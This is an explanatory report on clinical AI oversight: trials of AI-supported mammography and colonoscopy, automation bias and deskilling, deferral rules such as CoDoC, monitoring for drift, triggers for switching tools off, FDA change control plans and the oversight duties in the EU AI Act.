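The strongest contrary evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two people. The trial randomised 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial's main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment.

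| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse. But AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44%. Standard practice is two readings per mammogram, so the AI group averaged about 1.1, and most women in it must have had only one human reader.

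The results of MASAI and the NHS reader study can both be correct because MASAI counted every cancer, while the fall to 39% applied only to cancers that the AI had missed. In the example of 1,000 cancers, automation bias makes readers miss 32 more of the 100 cancers that the AI misses. Readers still find more cancers overall if the AI's marks raise detection of the other 900 by more than 3.6 percentage points.

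Clinicians are sometimes good at rejecting wrong AI advice. In the crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). Twelve readings, or one for every 10 AI errors, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse.

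AI also increases detection in colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. But the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025 because evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths was so uncertain. Zhou's own hospital tried one system for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

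### Colonoscopy without AI after months with it

Doctors who rely on such software might become worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its errors or take over when it fails. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of this risk in 2019, but for years nobody measured it in patients.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The decline remained significant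 after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other changes over the same months could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the centres' total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records did not capture. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

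The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. This could have happened because endoscopists lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or because the patients changed. In the 44 trials, AI multiplied the detection rate by about 1.21. If it had the same effect here, the rate without it would have been about 21%. That is close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved without AI, so their skill may have been unchanged and their patients may have had fewer adenomas. This argument is not conclusive because endoscopists in some of those trials may also have lost skill, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest.

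In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
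| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. The experienced group's rate could still have fallen to about 23%, within the margin of error, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their endoscopists had stopped using AI, whereas those in Poland alternated between days with and without it. Regular use might make doctors less attentive on days without AI, and the effect might fade once they stop using it altogether. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

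### Why the results differ

In most of these experiments, the clinician had no information that the AI lacked. Physicians with a language model did no better than the model alone, which may be because both were given the same facts in a written case. At the bedside, a doctor can examine the patient or order another test. This should make wrong advice easier to detect, although these trials did not measure by how much.

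In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably worsen errors from automation bias. Screening leaves little time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that NHS readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the planted errors still misled them, so more time is not enough by itself.

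*Rarity.* People searching for something rare tend to miss more of it. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, makes this point about breast screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), where he puts the share of women with cancer at about 0.4%. AI errors may be similar, because a reviewer who hardly ever finds one has little reason to keep looking hard. (Staff who hear mostly false alarms stop responding for much the same reason.)

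Suppose an AI makes one error per 200 outputs, or 50 in 10,000. A reviewer who catches half of them misses 25 and has to read 400 outputs for every error caught. The reviewer will also sometimes overrule correct outputs. If this happens with only 1% of the 9,950, the reviewer adds about 100 errors while removing 25. A hospital that counts only the errors caught would think the review was working well.

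If the AI improves to one error per 1,000 outputs, it makes 10 errors in 10,000. Even if the reviewer caught none of them, fewer would get through than the 25 in the first case. A better AI can therefore protect patients more than an attentive reviewer can. But it also makes the reviewer's job harder, because someone who checks 50 outputs a day would see an error about once every 20 working days.

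The experiments contain far more errors than a reliable product would make, so their participants have more reason to be suspicious than clinicians using such a product. Clinicians in practice may therefore catch a smaller share of errors.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but early suggestions with little explanation were more likely to mislead them. In Everett's trial, however, diagnosis improved whether clinicians made their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's. There is fairly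 good evidence that judging first reduces deference, but weaker evidence that it makes the final diagnosis more accurate. Judging first also takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time.

Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. The best test of a similar idea is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

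The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so it gave the physicians a kind of second opinion. The researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect such errors more easily than a mistake they would all make. ChatGPT's own confidence might have been less useful, since a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer.

Developers can also adjust what the AI marks. The NHS study's researchers advise vendors to set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss a false mark. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, since more marks lengthen reading times. Lowering the threshold for marking usually catches more cancers but also adds marks, so vendors would have to improve the software to follow both recommendations.

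Hospitals could also plant known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and correct them before they can affect a patient. This would measure what share of errors reviewers catch, though none of the trials described here tested whether it also keeps them alert. If a hospital planted 100 errors among 10,000 outputs and the reviewer caught 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Without planted errors, the hospital knows only about the errors that someone noticed. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including missed disease, or the measured rate would be too high.

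Regular practice without AI is a common suggestion for preserving skill, but none of these trials compared clinicians with and without such practice. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it is enough. Its endoscopists were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, that much practice did not prevent it.

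## Rules for when a person must step in, 2020 to 2026

Clinicians miss many AI errors even when their job is to check the output, so promising that a doctor will review everything is a weak safeguard by itself. An alternative is to specify in advance when a person must step in. Some of these rules apply to a single patient, such as when software sends an unclear scan to a radiologist instead of classifying it. Others apply to the whole system, such as when a hospital withdraws a model because its accuracy has fallen.

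### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In deferral, a model answers when its confidence is high and passes the remaining cases to a clinician. The clinician then reviews the cases where a second opinion is likely to matter, instead of thousands of outputs that are nearly all correct.

The right cut-off depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose a model gives each mammogram a calibrated probability $p$ of cancer. Let one reading by a radiologist cost 1 unit, a missed cancer 100 units and an unnecessary recall for more tests 5 units. If the model clears the woman, the expected cost is $100p$. If it recalls her, the expected cost is $5(1-p)$. Radiologists make mistakes too. If they miss 20% of cancers and wrongly recall 5% of healthy women, the expected cost of deferring is

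$$1 + 0.20 \times 100p + 0.05 \times 5(1-p) = 1.25 + 19.75p$$

The rule is to take the cheapest option for each woman.

| Probability of cancer | Model clears her | Model recalls her | Radiologist reads the scan | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.35 | Clear |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.75 | 2.24 | Radiologist |
| 40% | 40.00 | 3.00 | 9.15 | Recall |

With these costs, the radiologist should read every scan with a probability of cancer between about 1.6% and 15%. Above 15%, a radiologist's review mostly adds a chance of dismissing a real cancer. If radiologists never made mistakes, the range would be 1% to 80%, so a hospital needs to know the accuracy of both its radiologists and its software.

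### The CoDoC study

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Most of them worked for Google, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in July 2023. They trace models that can decline to answer to early work by Chow, but point out that research in that tradition ignored the accuracy of the person who takes over.

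CoDoC is a small program that runs on top of an existing diagnostic AI without altering it. It learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It uses these cases to estimate the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI, and it defers new cases in that range to clinicians. The user chooses how far it should favour sensitivity over specificity.

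A simpler method tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that worked best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many pairs tie, and the chosen pair may do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates first, which helped with small datasets but made almost no difference with large ones.

The main test used stored mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. (Counting cancers over such a long period makes every sensitivity look low.)

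| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| One reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When CoDoC was set to defer to two readers and reduce false positives, it found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading, with 0.7 readings per mammogram instead of 2.1. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

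The claim for the single-reader version is weaker. That version would have found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading, in exchange for about 100 fewer false alarms, and many screening programmes would not accept that trade. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload, but in their statistical tests they counted a sensitivity up to five percentage points lower as no worse.

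Deferral also works only if the person is right where the AI is wrong. The researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using images from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false positives for three of the products. It did not help the two most accurate ones, and the researchers showed that no cut-off on those products' scores could have helped much. Even when they fitted the rule to the test cases themselves, it performed very close to the AI alone.

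All these results come from simulations. The clinicians had read the images long before anyone singled out the difficult ones. Readers who receive only difficult scans might work more slowly or recall more women. The MASAI trial, in which AI support did no worse than double reading, tested a milder rule in actual screening. Its software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. A person still looked at every mammogram, whereas CoDoC would let the AI clear most of them alone.

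### When a model is confidently wrong

Deferral works only if a model's confidence is low when the model is likely to be wrong, and drift can make it confident in wrong answers. Suppose cancer becomes three times as common among the women at a screening centre, perhaps because the centre starts taking referrals from a clinic for high-risk families, and nobody adjusts the scores. By the same odds calculation as in the sepsis example, a score of 0.5% now means a true risk of about 1.5%. The lower cut-off should drop from 1.6% to about 0.5%, and until someone changes it, the software will keep clearing women whose scans a radiologist should read.

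A new scanner that makes tumours look fainter could do more harm, because the model might score them as healthy tissue. Suppose the software clears 8,000 mammograms a month without human review, and 0.3% of these women have cancer. It then misses 24 cancers a month. If drift raises the share to 1.5%, it misses 120, yet the number of cases it defers may hardly change. Radiologists can't notice the problem because they see none of those 120 scans, and the hospital doesn't find out that these women have cancer until they develop symptoms or have their next screening.

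CoDoC's results at a new site don't answer this objection, because the researchers first refitted the deferral rule with 8,783 labelled cases from that site. The site was an American screening centre that had contributed no data to the AI's training. The AI performed worse on women there, but CoDoC still did better than both the AI and the readers. A hospital whose patients are changing would have to collect new labelled cases before it could refit the rule in the same way.

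A deferral rule therefore needs a backup that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The software can refer any scan that looks unlike its training images to a radiologist, whatever the confidence score. Radiologists can also re-read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared, although rare errors take months to show up this way.

The deferral rate is also worth monitoring. If a model that normally defers 20% of cases starts deferring 50%, it is probably receiving unfamiliar images, and radiologists have two and a half times as many deferred cases to read.

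### What makers and hospitals told the FDA

It is hard to decide how bad a system's overall results must get before someone has to act. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public what prompts organisations to assess a deployed device more intensively, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The request was for discussion only and created no new duties.

Device makers mainly replied that they already have a system for this. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes several of their comments. AdvaMed, a trade association, opposed a separate framework for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed existing duties to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already collect and assess device logs and complaints.

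Manufacturers learn about crashes from complaints, but seldom about drift, because individual doctors can't see it. Manufacturers can use logs to detect a change in a model's inputs or outputs, but patients' outcomes are usually in hospital records, which manufacturers may not be able to see.

Hospitals want vendors to take more responsibility. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written on behalf of nearly 5,000 members, argues that hospitals struggle to find flaws in software whose workings they can't inspect. It calls for standards that would set performance measures and thresholds for further evaluation for vendors, and require them to keep users informed. It also notes that the FDA's form for reporting harm has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for drift.

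The American Hospital Association also wants the FDA to confirm that such standards would not cover decision-support tools that are not legally medical devices. These tools can also drift, so hospitals would have to set their own triggers for them.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents specialists in health data, gives the fullest description of a response. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025) recommends triggers for revalidation or corrective action, and hospital committees of clinicians, informaticians and technical experts. If a model works worse for one group of patients, AMIA suggests remedies including recalibration, targeted retraining and new guidance on use. Neither AMIA nor the hospital association gives a numerical threshold at which anyone would have to act.

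Clinical laboratories offer a partial precedent. ADLM, their professional association, says in its comment that laboratories already monitor the accuracy and reproducibility of every test system. A laboratory can measure a sample of known concentration each morning and hold back patients' results if the reading is off. The AI equivalent would be to run a set of known scans through the software. This would catch a bad update or a corrupted image feed, but not drift, because the known scans stay the same while the patients change.

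### Hospital monitoring programmes

The broadest American guidance for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, published in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health-care organisations and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals name the people responsible for monitoring AI tools, and check clinical decision tools more often than administrative tools. It also recommends that staff have a way to report errors to the hospital's leaders and the vendor, and that vendors tell the hospital about updates that may call for an unplanned check.

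The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to treat a major loss of performance after an update as a patient safety event, even if nobody was hurt. Their guidance is voluntary and contains no numerical triggers, deadlines or procedure for switching a tool off. The Joint Commission later launched a certification, which is also voluntary, 24x7 reported.

The American College of Radiology runs a more specific programme, a monitoring registry called Assess-AI. It collects the AI's results, patients' demographics, examination details and output from the radiologist's report, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality registry*. A hospital can compare its figures with national benchmarks and with those of places of a similar type and region, which helps to locate a problem. If the same product gets worse everywhere in the same week, an update is the likely cause, whereas a decline at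 one hospital probably comes from its scanners or patients.

According to Axis Imaging News, the registry measures how well the AI agrees with radiologists' reports. Measuring agreement takes little time or money, but automation bias can increase agreement without reducing errors.

Participation was low at first. In its slides, the American College of Radiology (2024) counted 18 centres it had recognised under its wider quality programme for AI and 48 more in progress, although it exchanges images and data with more than 40,000 imaging organisations. Other hospitals may monitor their models without joining, so these numbers measure only the reach of one programme. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, says that many organisations discover gaps in their testing and surveillance after they start using a tool. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and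 reactive.

According to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), in May 2026 the college published a practice parameter, its term for a professional guideline, which calls on organisations to keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them locally before use and monitor them for drift. The inventory matters because a hospital can't withdraw a tool promptly if nobody knows which departments use it.

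### A ladder of responses

These programmes and comments supply most parts of a response plan but don't put them in order. The plan below orders them for software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so labels arrive within a day or so. In this example, the hospital does 50 scans a day, 5 of which show a bleed, and the software flagged 90% of bleeds when the hospital accepted it. The triggers and deadlines are illustrative.

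| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Time allowed | What care reverts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 85% of bleeds or fewer flagged in a month, a drift alarm, or a vendor's update | Radiologist in charge of the tool | 5 working days | No change |
| Warn users | The decline is real, or nobody has explained it by the deadline | The same radiologist | Same day | Staff use the flags but draw no comfort from a missing one |
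| Restrict | The decline affects one scanner, site or group of patients | Head of radiology | 1 day | Staff rank the affected scans by the referring doctor's urgency |
| Return to shadow mode | Fewer than 75% of bleeds flagged, or two weeks without a known cause | Hospital's AI committee | 1 day | Staff rank all scans that way, while the software runs unseen |
| Switch off | Flags on the wrong patient's scan, or lost or delayed images | Any radiologist on duty | At once | As in shadow mode, with phone calls about urgent scans |

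The hospital need not take the steps in order. If flags appeared on the wrong patient's scan, it would be justified in going straight to the last step, switching the software off. Shadow mode is preferable unless even running the software is dangerous, because it lets the hospital keep collecting evidence about the software.

A trigger must be loose enough that chance variation rarely sets it off. With about 150 bleeds a month, an unchanged tool would flag 85% or fewer of them in two or three months out of 100. A hospital with 15 bleeds a month would see a result that low about one month in five, so it would need to combine several months of data or join a registry.

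The deadlines should depend on how quickly harm accumulates. If the share of bleeds that are flagged drops from 90% to 80%, one more bleed every two days is not moved to the top of the list. A department willing to tolerate ten such delays has 20 days to act from the start of the decline. If a drift alarm takes 12 days to sound, the department has 8 days left to investigate and decide. A monthly report could arrive after the 20 days have passed, so the plan also needs an alarm that updates with every case.

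The plan deliberately requires the least permission for its most drastic step, turning off the tool, because a radiologist who finds flags on the wrong patients at 3 a.m. can't wait for a committee, and the committee can reverse the decision the next day. Restoring the tool should be harder, with a month in shadow mode before the committee lets staff see its flags again. That month would supply about 150 more bleeds to test it on.

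Written triggers also mean staff don't have to argue for a pause. At Michigan, a limit on daily sepsis alerts might have prompted the 2020 pause before nurses had to complain.

### The costs of switching off

A model whose performance has declined can still be better than having no model. The hospital should therefore compare its current results with those of care given without the model, as well as with its past results.

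Suppose an AI marks a share $s$ of cancers on mammograms. On those cancers, it raises the readers' detection rate by $g$. On the cancers it misses, automation bias lowers their detection rate by $l$. Ignoring false alarms, the AI helps overall only if

$$s\,g > (1-s)\,l, \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

In the NHS reader study, $l$ was 32 percentage points. If $g$ is 5 points, the break-even value of $s$ is about 86%, so an AI that helped when it marked 90% of cancers would do net harm at 85%, even though 85% still sounds good. If $g$ is 10 points, the break-even value is about 76%. Most hospitals probably don't know $g$ for their own readers, so they can't yet set this trigger precisely.

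When a department switches off its AI, people also have to take over the AI's work. In the MASAI trial, AI support cut reading work by 44%. If a department had reduced its staff to match, the remaining staff would have 79% more reading to do without the AI (1 ÷ 0.56 = 1.79). Radiologists could work extra hours for a few days, but in a longer outage the department would have to bring in outside readers or postpone appointments, and postponing screening can delay cancer diagnosis.

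Staff may also be worse at the work than they once were. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is mixed, but a radiologist who joined after the AI arrived may never have done the job without it. A hospital could check how well staff work without the software by planning a day without it, with enough people on duty to cope if the work goes slowly.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* advises managers of operating theatres and sterile-supply departments to define fallback and override procedures as they prepare for AI. A useful procedure would name the people who take over, including at night, and require a check that they are available. Small hospitals will find this hardest. The American Hospital Association says many rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they may lack the staff and resources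 to oversee them. A hospital that buys AI because it has no radiologist at night has nobody to take over reading the scans, so it would need a contract with a remote reading service before the software goes live.

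## Updating a deployed device and deciding who must watch it, 2019 to 2026

A hospital that returns a failing model to shadow mode still needs someone to repair it. Left unchanged, the model will keep drifting, as the kidney-injury models did for nine years. But an updated version may make new errors, and the tests that supported the model's authorisation covered only the old version. Since 2019, regulators have sought a way to let makers update models without a new application each time. They have also had to decide who is responsible for noticing that a model needs an update.

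### Recalibrating, retraining and rolling back

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. If $p$ is the predicted risk and $p'$ the corrected one, the usual correction is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An engineer estimates $a$ and $b$ from recent patients whose outcomes are known. Changing $a$ moves every prediction up or down, which is the right repair when a disease has become more or less common. Changing $b$ alters how spread out the predictions are, and $b$ will be below 1 if the model has become overconfident. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%.

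Two numbers don't take much data to estimate. With 1,000 recent patients, 100 of whom had the outcome, an engineer can usually correct the overall odds to within about 25%. But recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as $b$ is positive, so it can't fix a model that gives its highest scores to the wrong people.

Retraining fits the model again on newer records, so it can learn that a fever now means something different. This needs many more labelled patient records, which are scarcest just after a sudden change. The retrained model also picks up whatever is wrong with the new records, including outcomes that the model's own alerts changed.

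A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still make some that the old version did not. Suppose the old version is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 80. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old errors and added 30 new ones. Staff who had learned where the old version was unreliable have no such experience with those 30.

Rolling back to the previous version is quick, needs no labelled data, and helps when the update caused the problem, but not when the hospital has changed. For example, if a laboratory replaced its analyser and the maker retrained the model for the new readings, the old version would receive readings it was never built for.

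| Repair | When it works | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Scores are too high or too low, but the ranking is good | Often hundreds of recent labelled patients | A poor ranking remains |
| Retraining | Inputs relate to the outcome differently, or the label was wrong | Often thousands of labelled patients, and others for testing | New errors, or lessons from distorted records |
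| Rollback | The last update caused the failure | The old version with its old settings | The old version no longer suits the hospital |

Davis and colleagues, who had followed the kidney-injury models, published a procedure in 2019 for choosing the smallest update that would suffice. In their simulations, it generally recommended little or no change when only the mix of patients had shifted. It recommended correcting $a$ alone when the outcome had become more or less common, and refitting the model when the link between risk factors and outcome had changed. These updates calibrated the model at least as well as more complicated ones did. On real hospital admissions, however, small samples led it to choose simpler updates than later results would have justified.

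Of these repairs, only retraining can fix a model that predicts the wrong outcome, and only if someone changes the training label, as the developer of the health-care cost software did. Retraining that software on newer cost data would have reproduced the problem. The evidence for rollback comes more from ordinary software failures, such as the CrowdStrike outage, than from clinical studies.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

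Under the FDA's ordinary rule, a maker needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that wanted to retrain its model every three months could face four applications a year. The rule therefore gave makers a reason not to update a model whose performance was declining.

In April 2019 the FDA proposed in a discussion paper that a maker's first application describe the changes it expected to make to the device and include a protocol for making and testing them. The FDA would review both along with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan, called a predetermined change control plan, the maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with it.

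The law itself contains little detail. It lets the FDA require a plan to include the labelling that users need as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended, and performance requirements for the changes. The details are in guidance, which the agency had on its priority list for fiscal 2024, according to RAPS (2023), and finished in December 2024. It recommends that a plan contain:

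1. a description of each planned change, specific enough for the maker to test, including whether it will reach every device or only some sites, and whether it will happen automatically;
2. a modification protocol, which covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and tell users about it;
3. an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

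Makers don't have to follow the guidance, but they do have to follow an authorised plan. They can't release an update under the plan if it fails the plan's tests, and they have to apply in the ordinary way for any significant change the plan doesn't cover.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides the user in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost three years before the new law, and later singled it out because its maker had used a change control plan for future modifications. This was a fairly cautious place to start, because although a poor update might produce worse pictures, a clinician still interprets them.

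An update plan is safer if it compares each new version with the one the FDA first authorised, rather than with the previous version. Suppose software flags 90% of bleeds on brain scans, and a plan lets each version flag up to 2 percentage points fewer than the last. Every update could pass, and after five of them the software might flag only 80%. The maker also needs fresh test scans. If it tries many versions on the same scans and keeps the best, it will partly be choosing a version that happens to suit those scans.

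Change plans could also be useful for devices without AI. The FDA's guidance list for fiscal 2026 included a separate guidance on change plans for medical devices in general, according to NSF, a testing and certification organisation.

### The unfinished guidance on monitoring

A change plan governs how a maker updates a model but doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices when an update is due. The FDA addressed this in draft guidance on 6 January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says the draft covers what makers should submit and how they should design, deploy and maintain AI devices. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, writes in *AI as health care* that it encourages makers to test performance across representative groups of patients and to monitor for drift after launch.

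The draft has moved slowly. The FDA had made writing it a priority for fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. For fiscal 2026, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* put the final version on the FDA's B-list, for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit". It was still unfinished when that year ended. On 1 October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The public can comment on the fiscal 2027 list until 30 November.

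Even the final version will be a set of recommendations. US legal requirements after authorisation mostly concern events. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. A model that gets slightly worse each month may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable. The FDA can require more monitoring for a particular device, but no general US rule requires anyone to measure drift.

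### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has put much more of this into binding law, although the main duties do not apply yet. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI-driven medical device is high-risk if the EU's medical-device rules require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI devices. The exceptions are mostly low-risk products that their makers can self-certify.

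Human oversight is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*. The maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
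- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each output of a medical device, so a self-dosing pump with a human on the loop can comply. Because the article refers to a safe state, a ventilator's stop button would have to end automatic control but keep the preset breaths running.

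Article 14's requirement about automation bias looks weaker. Physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still followed many of the errors that researchers had planted in the output they were shown. A maker could satisfy the requirement with a warning in the manual, which would do little to help a tired radiologist. An estimate of how often users catch the system's errors would be more informative, but the article does not require one.

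Hospitals have duties of their own as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the maker first.

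Europe therefore requires hospitals to suspend use under conditions where American guidance lets the hospital decide. But Article 26 sets no numerical threshold for poor performance, so a hospital would still need written triggers like the ones for the brain-scan software. It also leaves the hospital to arrange care during the suspension.

Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for breast screening. The CoDoC researchers counted cancers that doctors confirmed up to 39 months after a mammogram. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check the software's output for most of those women.

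The European Commission's *Article 72* requires makers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Makers that already have a monitoring system under medical-device law can add these elements to it. The weak point is the source of the data. The article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a maker can have an excellent plan and still receive no outcome data from hospitals.

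The Act has a counterpart to the American change plan. A change that may affect compliance normally requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the maker determined the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. The binding rule is Article 43(4), which SpringLex (2024) reproduces unofficially. Its wording fits a model that adapts by itself. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a locked model that the maker retrains and releases twice a year, while the American guidance covers both kinds.

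### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act, and medical device makers asked for an exemption from its direct requirements. The European Parliament proposed to move the medical device laws from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, lawmakers write equivalent requirements into each industry's own rules.

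The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moves only machinery to Section B and leaves medical devices in Section A. The high-risk requirements for medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

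Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Read literally, it has required makers to monitor their high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check, so the duty probably has little practical effect on medical devices before 2028. Makers still have to monitor their products under the medical-device rules in the meantime.

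The amendments contain an exception that bears directly on updates. A device already on the market before the 2028 date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If the maker has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can go on selling others of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.)

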